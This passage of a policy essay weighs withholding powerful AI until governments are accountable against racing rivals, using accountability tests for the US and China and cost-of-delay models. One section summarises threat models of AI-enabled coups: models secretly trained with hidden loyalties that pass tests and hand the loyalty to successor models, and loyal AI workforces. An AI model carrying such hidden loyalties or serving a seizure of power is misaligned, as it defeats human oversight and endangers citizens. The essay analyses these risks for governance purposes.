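The government's accountability for the review is even weaker. A hospital that wants early access to a model so it can repair its computers doesn't know what standard it has to meet. If officials exclude the hospital, it can't rely on the order in court, because the order has a clause saying it creates no enforceable rights against the government. That clause is standard in executive orders, but here it applies to a process with classified tests and confidential rules.

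On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 27 other groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. The groups argued that early access to frontier models could give officials the power to deny or restrict access for everyone else. They also argued that secret rules might favour the largest laboratories, which know the rules, over smaller and open-source ones, and that Congress needed to see the framework before it could write a law on the same subject.

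The groups accepted that some parts might have to stay secret. A published test could help developers train a model to score low on it, or show criminals which weaknesses to look for. But the government could publish who makes each decision, what reasons they may rely on, how long they have and whether anyone can appeal, without revealing the test questions. Congress and the press would then know what to ask the NSA, though publication alone would not make the agency accountable.

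### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. The company's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI described its arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

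An evaluator with an employee's access can compare what a company tells the public with what its engineers tell each other. This is much better than testing a finished model from outside. Redactions are less of a problem if the evaluator can say that something important is missing. A delay matters more when a new model is weeks from release.

The evaluators can't stop the company from training or releasing a model, and since it let them in voluntarily, it could decide not to renew the arrangement. Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners report to a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business, while METR reports to the public, which has no such powers. If Congress created an agency that could act on the reports, the same six people would have far more power with the same access. Even then, access to a laboratory would not show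 them how a government uses the model afterwards.

### Why a threshold is hard to set

Accountability comes in degrees, and a government may answer to its courts for how it taxes people but to no one for how it spies on them. Supporters of waiting need a threshold below perfect accountability, which no government will ever reach, but above merely holding elections, since in some countries elections change nothing. The threshold should be strictest where AI would add most to a government's power, which is probably in surveillance, policing and war.

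A government can also meet the threshold and later fall below it. Suppose a country qualifies in 2028, acquires powerful AI and elects a would-be dictator in 2032. Nobody can make the state give the technology back. An assessor should therefore look at rules that the next leader can't easily cancel and give little weight to the current leader's character. Executive orders are weak by this standard. President Joe Biden's 2023 order required companies to report on their largest training runs, and Trump rescinded it.

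Secret military work is even harder to hold accountable. The U.S. Government's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, a framework from Biden's presidency, promised accountable military use "within a responsible human chain of command and control". A chain of command makes officers answer to their superiors and, eventually, to the president. But dictators' armies also have a chain of command, and it doesn't settle who can question the person at the top.

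Keohane's *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* reduces accountability to two conditions. The body an institution answers to must have information about it and be able to punish it. Secrecy removes the information, and a legislature can't cut the budget of a programme it has never heard of. The usual remedy is to give a smaller body access to the secret information, such as a committee of legislators who may read classified papers. This protects the public only if the members understand what they read and are willing to defy the government.

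### Six tests for any government

The tests below depend on what has happened, because written rights alone prove little. China's constitution, for example, guarantees freedom of speech. To pass, an institution should also show that what happened was based on a law or constitutional rule that the leader can't cancel alone.

1. A body outside the executive can inspect secret military and intelligence programmes, including those that use AI, and has recently done so.
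2. Officials who mislead that body lose their jobs or face prosecution.
3. A court has ruled against the country's leader on something important, and the leader obeyed.
4. Voters have removed a sitting leader, who then left office.
5. Journalists and insiders have exposed serious official wrongdoing and stayed out of prison.
6. A foreigner whom the government harmed has been able to win redress from it.

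The United States has fairly strong powers of inspection on paper. The intelligence committees of Congress have a legal right to information about secret programmes, and the Senate's committee spent years investigating the CIA's treatment of prisoners. CIA staff searched the committee's computers during that investigation. Outsiders can't easily know whether either committee has examined military AI closely. In China the army answers to the Communist Party's leadership, and Xi Jinping heads both the Party and the commission that commands the army. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, has formal authority over that commission, but there is no public record of it using that authority to investigate a secret programme.

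The United States fails the test on misleading the inspectors. In March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Documents leaked that June by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, showed that it did. Clapper apologised, kept his job until 2017 and never faced charges. China punishes officials far more readily, and in June 2024 the Party expelled two former defence ministers for corruption. But they had to answer to Xi's party, which would not protect against Xi misusing the technology himself.

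American courts can bind a president. In 1974 the Supreme Court ordered Richard Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations, and he complied and resigned within three weeks. In 2024, however, the court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. Chinese citizens can sue government agencies and sometimes win, but they cannot sue over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and no court can overrule the Party's leaders.

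The United States and China differ most on elections. Trump lost in 2020 and left office in January 2021, although he first tried to overturn the result. Xi has never faced a contested national election. The National People's Congress gave him a third term as president in 2023 by 2,952 votes to none.

American treatment of people who expose wrongdoing has been mixed. The newspapers that published Snowden's documents won a Pulitzer Prize, while Snowden faces espionage charges and lives in Russia. In China, a court jailed Zhang Zhan, a citizen journalist, for four years after she reported from Wuhan at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

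Foreigners can't count on the law to hold either the American or the Chinese government accountable. The CIA imprisoned Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, in Afghanistan in 2004 after mistaking him for someone else. American courts dismissed his lawsuit because hearing it could reveal state secrets. In 2016, the Philippines won an international ruling against China's claims in the South China Sea, but China refused to accept it.

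The United States is clearly more accountable than China, especially to its own citizens. It passes the tests on courts and elections, partly passes those on inspection and exposure, and fails those on misleading inspectors and redress for foreigners. China fails all six, although its officials can face severe punishment from above. These results don't depend on Trump or Xi alone, since several of the American failures happened under earlier presidents of both parties.

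Someone who cares mainly about elections and courts could therefore call the United States accountable enough now, but someone who expects governments to use powerful AI mostly in secret, or against people abroad, would have to say that neither country is accountable enough.

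## The case for waiting until governments are accountable

The waiting argument has five premises:

1. Powerful AI lets whoever commands it act without the soldiers, officials and workers who can now refuse.
2. No present institution is accountable enough to hold that power.
3. Abuse of it would be hard to reverse.
4. Waiting gives institutions a real chance to improve.
5. The loss from waiting is smaller than the loss it prevents.

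Anyone who accepts all five claims should want powerful AI withheld from every company and government, including their own. The argument needs claims about what a delay would achieve and what would be lost by it, as well as about the danger of abuse. If that danger will be just as great in twenty years, waiting twenty years achieves nothing.

### The human veto

In August 1991 hard-line Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to take over the government. They wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed after three days. Anyone who needs other people's labour can be blocked by their refusal in this way, regardless of the law.

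Even a dictator needs people to fight, administer the country and keep the economy running. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, explains how AI could remove that need. Once AI can do the work, a small group could seize power without such people, even in an established democracy.

The most visible route is a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader. A president might first use AI to analyse intelligence, then to run cyber-operations, then to fly armed drones. Each step looks like a sensible way to save money, but if the systems take instructions from the president's office, the president eventually has an army and a civil service that will carry out an illegal order.

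Hidden loyalties are harder to notice. Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve him secretly while behaving normally in tests. The army could then buy the model in good faith and install it in its weapons. Because AI systems help build their successors, the model could also pass the loyalty on to later models that nobody had tampered with directly.

The last route is exclusive access. Only a few people in a company or government can use the most capable models, and they put millions of copies to work on hacking, weapons design, propaganda and planning the coup itself. Their opponents have to respond with weaker models or none.

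AI would also make a plot easier to keep secret. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has a one percent chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that nobody talks is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does enough of the work that the plotters need only ten people, the chance rises to about 90 percent.

*Liberty by Design*, an online book about governing a society run by machines, says that staff who refuse unethical tasks and whistleblowers who report them act as implicit guardrails of democracy. Its claim that most soldiers would never fire on civilians is too hopeful. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters. The army jailed him and sent other commanders, whose soldiers killed at least hundreds of people. Even though such refusals often fail, an automated army would free a ruler from having to pay soldiers, persuade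 them and worry about which of them will refuse.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and to check them for hidden loyalties. The refusals would work well against a rogue colonel using a model that somebody else had trained, but badly against a government that could order a version without them.

### A state too strong or too weak

AI could also upset the balance between a government and its citizens without a coup. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) start from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain it. According to *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), China left the corridor in 1949 when the state became dominant,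 while in the Democratic Republic of the Congo both state and society have stayed weak.

AI strengthens the state by making surveillance cheap. Police now look through camera footage after somebody reports a crime, but an AI system could watch every camera constantly. Bullock and colleagues give a small example from 2022, when American regulators made Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty junctions. Police tolerate the habit in people, but the software made every instance visible. Nearly everyone breaks some minor rule, so a government that could see every offence would have a lawful reason to arrest almost any critic.

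Automation also removes officials who use their own judgement. A tax inspector can decide that a widow made an honest mistake, and a thousand inspectors will decide such cases slightly differently. If one central system replaces them, the few people who control it decide every case.

Bullock and colleagues are equally worried about a state that is too weak. If private groups adopt AI faster than the government does, they could hide their money, invent false identities and organise insurrections that officials can't follow. Bullock's *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* warns that a government that moves too slowly lets bad actors "run circles around" it. A government that gave up AI alone would be weaker but no more accountable. The argument for waiting therefore has to apply to companies and private citizens as well.

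AI could also strengthen the people who check governments. *Liberty by Design* proposes that legislatures and courts use AI to supervise an executive that uses it too. A parliamentary committee with ten staff could then read every contract a ministry signs, which no committee can do now. But AI can't read files that an agency refuses to hand over, so the committee needs a right to the files before better tools will help it. An executive with its own systems and secrecy laws would also probably be ahead of its overseers from the start.

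### Why no present institution qualifies

Of the six tests of accountability set out earlier, the United States clearly passes only those on courts and elections, and China passes none. The history of nuclear weapons, which a critic could cite in reply, is poor evidence about how governments would use powerful AI. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, and no president has used that power to become a dictator. But nuclear weapons are of little use against one's own citizens. They can't read letters, run a ministry or arrest the leader of the opposition, and powerful AI could do all three.

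Companies are no better placed to make this decision. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, argue that a board of directors cannot represent everyone whose life the technology would change. They want the public to decide whether to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly what this dispute calls powerful AI), and they want that decided before the question of how to make it safe. They also distinguish democratic input from democratic control, because a company can ask the public how its model should behave and still decide which questions to ask and which answers to follow.

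Lazar and Pascal add a requirement that most definitions of accountability leave out, which is that people keep using the controls they have. A parliament might have every legal power over an AI system that sets hospital budgets, but stop using that power because the system is nearly always right. After ten years, no member would know enough to challenge the system, so an institution that was fit to command AI at the start could become unfit by habitually deferring to it.

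### Whether abuse could be undone

Dictatorships usually end because insiders turn on the ruler, mass protests break out, a foreign army invades, or the ruler dies without an agreed successor. A ruler with powerful AI needs fewer insiders and can detect plots earlier. He could also leave his successor a police force that obeys from the first day.

Even a ruler who agreed to give up the technology could not prove that he had done so. Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out in *The Closing Window* that the largest models anyone can download take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many chips, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running one takes only a few, which a deposed president could hide in a basement.

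A tyranny that depended on AI might not last. The Soviet Union looked permanent until shortly before it fell, and dependence on AI might make a regime fragile in new ways. One software flaw could disable its whole army at once. Nobody has seen such a regime, so nobody can be confident about whether it would endure. The case for waiting doesn't depend on the tyranny lasting forever, since forty years of it would ruin most of the lives lived under it. But a shorter tyranny would justify less delay to prevent it.

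### Whether institutions would use the time

Governments can become more accountable within a few years. In December 1974 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The Senate investigated, then set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976. In 1978 Congress passed a law requiring the government to get a special court's approval for spying inside the country. These reforms began with a scandal, though, and did not hold up well. The same court later approved, in secret, the mass collection of phone records that Edward Snowden exposed.

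Governments can also become less accountable while people wait for them to improve. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, reported a decline in global freedom every year from 2006 to 2024.

Supporters of waiting can answer that the release condition would give leaders a motive to reform. If a president wants powerful AI and can get it only after outsiders inspect his spy agencies, he has a reason to let them in. This is a good answer only if he can't get the technology any other way, since he has no need to reform if he can build it secretly.

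In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes several ways governments could lose the ability to withhold AI. Chips could spread to too many places for anyone to track, or developers could learn to train models on small, scattered groups of computers. A developer could release a dangerous model that people then copy. Citizens and businesses could also come to depend so heavily on AI that voters would not accept a halt. Barnett considers some changes reversible, such as a state's refusal to admit inspectors, but others, such as the release of a dangerous model, almost impossible to reverse.

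Nobody will be able to tell when the last chance to halt AI development is passing, because researchers can't determine how many untracked chips are too many or predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. Barnett therefore wants governments to start now by tracking chips, keeping chip production in a few places and requiring companies to report what their models can do. These measures don't halt development, so a legislator who was unsure about the argument for waiting could support them all to keep a later halt possible.

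The argument depends on governments keeping the option to restrain AI. If they build it first and plan to restrain it only if their institutions prove inadequate, they may no longer be able to. But if their ability to restrain AI is disappearing anyway, they can't wait for a reform that takes thirty years.

### Whether people can learn without the real thing

Perhaps nobody can learn to govern powerful AI before it exists. Bostrom (2026) makes a similar point about safety in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He expects moderate progress while researchers can study only weaker models, then a burst of progress once they can test the real system, until the easy discoveries run out. In many cases he favors a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

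The point about learning probably holds for accountability too. Legislators write better rules for things they have seen, and regulators learned something about traffic law from the Tesla recall that they might not have worked out in advance. But a pause after the system exists is much riskier for accountability than for safety. During the pause, a few people in a company or government would have exclusive access to the most powerful technology in the world, which is one route to a coup.

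Governments can learn a lot from the models they already have. Bullock and colleagues recommend experiments at every level, from local trials to international rules. A city could let an AI system handle parking appeals for a year, give an elected committee full access to its records, and check whether the committee ever overruled it. The experiment would show little about armed drones, but if the committee couldn't supervise parking appeals, it would not be ready to oversee an army.

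### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom thinks advanced AI could eventually cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, because refusing it is dangerous too.

His simplest model covers only people alive now, and the risk it considers is that AI kills everyone. Without superintelligence, an average person has 40 years left. With it, everyone might have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

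(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be about 33 percent. When Bostrom allows for the possibility that waiting makes AI safer, the best delay is usually a few years at most.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls the accelerationism of Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" under present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's model suggests that older people should be in more of a hurry than younger ones, but that assumes they agree about the risk. The model's arithmetic would also justify killing 97 people in every 100 so that the other three could live for 1,400 years, since the average would rise from 40 years to 42.

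The model can be adapted to tyranny. Let *p* be the chance that handing over AI now leads to lasting tyranny, and let *s* be the value of life under that tyranny as a share of the value of life if all goes well. Handing it over now is then worth

1 − *p*(1 − *s*),

where 1 is the value of a good outcome. Suppose *p* is 30 percent. If tyranny is as bad as death, *s* is zero and the result is 0.70. If life under tyranny is half as good as life in freedom, the result is 0.85.

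Waiting a year means some people die before the benefits arrive. About 62 million people die each year, or roughly three quarters of one percent of the world's population, which is well below the 1 in 40 that Bostrom's simplest model assumes. At the real rate, a year's wait is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of tyranny by about half a percentage point when tyranny is as bad as death, or by 1.3 points when it is half as bad. Both figures assume that AI would have saved everyone who died that year. New drugs need trials and factories, so AI would have saved fewer people, and the real thresholds are lower.

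Delaying AI would do serious harm, but that does not settle whether to wait. A year's delay could easily be worthwhile if a government used it to give inspectors real power over its spy agencies. If the government only held hearings, the delay might not reduce the risk at all, and its citizens would have lost a year of medical progress for nothing. The case for waiting is stronger when future generations are counted, because they would lose little if AI arrived ten years late but could lose almost everything under a lasting tyranny.

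The calculation also assumes that nobody else builds powerful AI in the meantime, which supporters of the rivalry argument deny.

### A pause that never ends

If the release condition is never met, waiting becomes a permanent ban. In March 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for what was supposed to be three months. That summer its parliament voted to phase out nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in 2023. Bostrom warns that a pause on AI could become permanent in the same way, even if nobody formally decides that it should.

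Some pauses do end, as one in biology did. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They met the next year to write safety rules, the American government issued guidelines in 1976, and the work resumed. The scientists who stopped the research wanted to resume it, and they could write the rules themselves. Accountable government is a much harder condition to meet, because the politicians who would have to bring it about would lose power by doing so, and the people who most wanted AI would have little say over how parliament oversees the intelligence agencies.

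A deadline would prevent a permanent pause, but a government that refused to reform could then get the technology just by waiting. People who think tyranny is likely and would last can accept the risk of a permanent pause. It is harder to accept for those who care most about people dying now, because another 62 million people die with each further year of waiting, even after the easiest reforms have been made.

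### The circularity objection

Supporters of waiting don't trust governments with powerful AI, yet they need governments to enforce the wait. Bostrom lists this problem among the ways a pause could go wrong, since enforcement might need a strong system of control that could push the world towards totalitarianism. The objection is especially awkward because it uses one of the argument's own premises: if no government is accountable enough to command AI, it is hard to see why one should decide who may build it.

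The powers involved are considerable. Under the plan that Barnett examines, governments would:

- ban any training run above a set amount of computing;
- move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres;
- track new chips from the factory onwards;
- restrict research that makes AI more capable or easier to train in secret;
- let other countries check that they were obeying the same rules.

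Officials might enforce the limits on research by keeping track of AI researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. A vindictive government could use those interviews to frighten scientists who criticised it. A corrupt government could close one company's data centre but let one owned by a friend of the president stay open.

The If Anyone Builds It page *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* gives the usual reply. It accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone. The page argues that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies and have used it against chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. It adds that the ban would also apply to governments, and that officials could enforce it without interfering much in ordinary people's lives because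 frontier AI needs so many specialised chips and so much electricity.

The reply is more convincing when one compares the worst that each power could do. A corrupt inspectorate could commit serious abuses, such as ruining a company or persecuting several thousand researchers, but it could not replace an army or watch every citizen. It would depend on human inspectors, lawyers and judges, any of whom could leak a document or refuse an order. Powerful AI would remove this human veto. Parliament could also abolish the inspectorate with an ordinary law.

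This comparison depends on the ban also binding the state. If a law stopped companies from training large models but exempted the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, the government could build powerful AI and prevent anyone else from doing so. Bostrom warns that a national-security exemption would reduce democratic oversight and could make an AI-assisted coup more likely. By the standards of the waiting argument, such a law would probably be worse than no ban. Without a ban, several companies and agencies would at least have similar models and could expose one another's abuses.

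Somebody then has to enforce the ban against the state. Domestic courts and legislatures are the obvious candidates, but they are weakest at overseeing secret military programmes. Foreign inspectors have the advantage that the president can't dismiss them. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties, although neither trusted the other. Barnett expects states to resist similar inspections of military data centres and classified research, which inspectors would most need to see. Satellite pictures, electricity use and chip sales records could reveal a large secret project, but would be less useful for detecting a small one.

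The powers needed to enforce a ban also grow with time. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, and Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, a training run that now needs 10,000 chips would need about 41 after five years. At the higher rate, it would need about three after two years. Inspectors who began by visiting a few huge data centres would end up searching offices and homes.

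Restricting research would slow this down, but it would mean policing what scientists study and publish. Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would require some restrictions. *If Anyone Builds It* claims only that a ban imposed today could be mild, and concedes that if research continues, people might do serious AI development on a laptop in ten years. The American intelligence reforms of the 1970s took nearly four years, so a wait long enough to reform government would probably require controls on research too.

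Governments may be tempted to use AI for enforcement, such as to read researchers' messages or monitor every chip for suspicious activity. That would remove the human veto from the one part of the system where it still worked. A law could require human inspectors to make every decision to search, question or punish, though this would slow enforcement.

The waiting argument would eventually allow a government to have powerful AI. The officials who enforce the ban would then have a strong interest in declaring their own government ready, so somebody else would have to make that decision. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this further difficulty because they don't want anyone to build superintelligence in anything like today's world.

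The circularity objection is strong against a long ban, and stronger against one that exempts the state. It is much weaker against a short ban that covers military projects, relies on human inspectors and expires unless parliament renews it. Such a ban is much narrower than withholding AI until government is fully accountable.

### If partial accountability is enough

The argument for waiting depends most on the claims that abuse would be hard to reverse and that institutions would improve in the time available. The human veto would matter much less if voters could remove a tyrant at the next election. Unless institutions improve, waiting protects people only if it becomes permanent. The claim that the veto would be lost is easier to defend, because it follows almost directly from what powerful AI is. The claim that institutions would improve rests on a few examples of reform, and institutions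 have declined globally for nearly two decades.

Requiring only partial accountability makes improvement more likely and the wait shorter. Suppose the risk of lasting tyranny is 30 percent now, three years of work on inspections and courts would cut it to 15 percent, and seventeen more years of reform would cut it to 12 percent. These numbers are invented, but they follow a common pattern in which reforms become harder after the first few. If tyranny is as bad as death, the options can be compared by the chance that a person lives until AI is handed over and then escapes tyranny. At the present death rate, that chance for people alive today is 70 percent with no wait, 83 percent with a three-year wait, and 76 percent with a twenty-year wait. People born later lose nothing from the delay, so the twenty-year wait is slightly better for them, with an 88 percent chance of escaping tyranny compared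 with 85 percent after three years.

A lower standard also weakens the case against handing AI over today. If only elections and courts count, the United States already qualifies and has no reason to wait. If the standard also required outside inspection of secret programmes, there would still be a delay, but supporters could say fairly exactly which laws would end it.

Partial accountability could also justify partial use. A government might be accountable enough to use AI in hospitals but not in policing or war, and allowing the hospital use would save many of the people who would die under a complete halt. But powerful AI is general-purpose. A model that can design a cancer drug can probably also plan a cyberattack, and anyone with full access to it can change its instructions. Until outsiders can check what a government does with its copy, a government allowed to use the model in hospitals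 has most of what it would need to use it elsewhere.

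## The case for building because rivals will

Supporters of the rivalry argument think that no single country can decide whether powerful AI will exist. It can decide only whether somebody else has it first. Their argument has four premises:

1. A rival will build powerful AI whatever one's own side does.
2. Whoever builds it first gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. The rival's command of it would be worse than one's own side's.
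4. Restraint buys too little safety or accountability to make up for the lost lead.

Someone who accepts all four premises can still believe that powerful AI would let any ruler do without soldiers and officials. If the premises hold, waiting would let the worse ruler get powerful AI first, and that danger would remain. The first premise is a prediction about China and depends mostly on evidence about its chips and plans. The other three also depend on what a lead is for and who would hold it.

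### How its supporters put it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published an early full statement of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He expected China's leaders to make an extraordinary effort once they saw what AI could do. He argued that China could build power stations faster than America and steal the algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a lag of months might become permanent.

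The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opens by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has stated the fourth premise bluntly: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

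In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. His plan was to deny China chips and chip-making equipment, which would give democracies a buffer of a few years that they could use to build more carefully. By December he thought a joint pause with China was unlikely but worth attempting.

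Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes this argument with two scenarios. In the better one, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls, and American models released in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China could still gain more from AI than the United States, because it puts its models to work faster in its economy and army and sells cheap systems to poorer countries.

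### Whether the first builder wins for good

Some supporters expect the first builder to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Bostrom coined the term in 2014, according to Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, and defined it as enough of an advantage to achieve "complete world domination". Mateusz separates four claims that people usually run together:

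- AI could in principle give a superpower such an advantage.
- It would be good for America to have it.
- America could get it soon enough to justify the cost.
- Trying would still be America's best bet after its rivals had reacted.

Most of the debate is about the last claim, and people on both sides often take the others for granted.

In Aschenbrenner's account of how the advantage might come about, AI systems take over AI research and quickly produce much better systems. Billions of copies then work on weapons and fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Robot factories turn the designs into billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with technology 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while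 Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks that better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and interceptors could stop any remaining missiles. Amodei isn't sure that any of this is feasible, but he considers the stakes too high to rely on nuclear deterrence. The law professors Arbel and Tokson reply that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so hackers could not easily disable them. They add that the danger of a Chinese attack grows with America's advantage, because if China's leaders believed that America was months away from being able to disarm them, they might attack while they still could.

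A country can also win a battle without imposing its will. The coalition that defeated Iraq's army in 1991 left Saddam Hussein in power, and he ruled for another twelve years. Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and the later war in Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to get the governments it wanted. These cases offer limited reassurance, because occupying armies fail partly for lack of soldiers and information, and powerful AI could supply both.

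An American government would still have to decide what to do with its lead. Arbel and Tokson argue that a military victory would last only if America conquered China, destroyed its ability to do AI research or threatened it with annihilation. They say politicians who want that should admit it. Aschenbrenner's milder plan would have America use its lead to make other countries accept safety rules, as it did with nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union and China had already built their own nuclear weapons by the time of the treaty against spreading them, so America's early lead did not let it dictate terms to the rivals that mattered most.

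The main alternative view is that no country can win an AI race outright, because AI is a general technology that spreads. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares AI to the atomic bomb, over which America soon lost its monopoly. The article recommends trying to "win the AI future" instead of a race. That would depend on building power stations, reviving manufacturing and getting ordinary companies to use AI.

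Advances in AI have so far spread quickly between developers. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. The company kept its method secret, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a similar model four months later. Developers also copy one another through distillation, training one model on another's answers. Anthropic found that three Chinese companies had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

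*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that on one public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Those figures are old, and a chatbot ranking is a poor guide to military power. Yet the gap narrowed while America had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and attracted far more private investment.

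Factories are harder to copy than ideas, and Arbel and Tokson concede that a few countries have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Anthropic bases its case on chips because having more of them allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. The resulting models then help to build their successors. In Anthropic's view, Chinese laboratories have stayed close largely through smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation, all of which governments could restrict.

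Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns from AI systems improving themselves, and they add that a rival would also speed up once its own systems began to do so. If they are right, a rival that starts six months late will eventually close most of the gap in capability. But if each generation of models keeps arriving faster than the last, those six months could become a gap of several generations.

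A smaller advantage is much more plausible. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to find flaws in American infrastructure before anyone else had it. Even a few months' lead could do serious harm. That is a good reason to prefer being ahead, but it doesn't justify taking whatever risks are needed to stay there.

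Anthropic itself objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest instead. This is a problem for anyone who wants to win first and make power accountable afterwards, because in a contest with no end, a government can always say it is too early to accept limits.

### Worse for whom

China fails all six accountability tests set out earlier, but how a regime is organised is not enough to predict what it would do with powerful AI. China might use it to repress its own people, attack its neighbours or spread its censorship abroad, and the evidence for each is different.

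The evidence is strongest for repression at home because it is already happening. In Xinjiang, security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to control the region's Uyghurs. Aschenbrenner expects loyal AI systems to examine every citizen for signs of dissent.

But an American lead would do little for the people of Xinjiang. Amodei concedes that even with a balance of power between countries, each could use AI to repress its own population. A model two years behind the best might be good enough to read everyone's messages. The danger of repression in China is therefore a better argument for denying China chips than for building faster in America.

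The evidence that China would use AI to dominate the world is thinner. Aschenbrenner writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). Mateusz thought in 2025 that the Party treated AI as one priority among many and was more interested in particular applications than in general intelligence. But China's army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. China also claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, so people there have far more to fear from a Chinese lead in AI than people in Brazil do.

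Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, raised a milder worry in a discussion at the Carnegie Endowment. He said that if much of the world ran on Chinese AI, its models would spread the Chinese Communist Party's outlook to other countries. That would be bad, but preventing it would justify much less risk than preventing an invasion of Taiwan, because a user in Kenya could switch to another chatbot more easily than Taiwan could recover from an invasion.

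The comparison also depends on how one's own government would behave. Amodei ranks democracies that lead in AI as the second most worrying group, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. He notes that some safeguards against using armies and spies on citizens are "already gradually eroding in some democracies". American officials could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. Until now that would have been pointless because nobody could listen to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out which citizens were loyal.

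Aschenbrenner has a good but conditional reason for preferring democracies. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he rests his case on democracies' ability to discover and correct their errors rather than on American values being better. An American president who used AI to escape elections and courts would destroy that ability, and with it Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting America to win.

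A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the United States has a 90 percent chance of getting powerful AI first. Lasting tyranny follows in 40 percent of cases if it does, and in 90 percent if China is first. The total risk of tyranny is then

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45,

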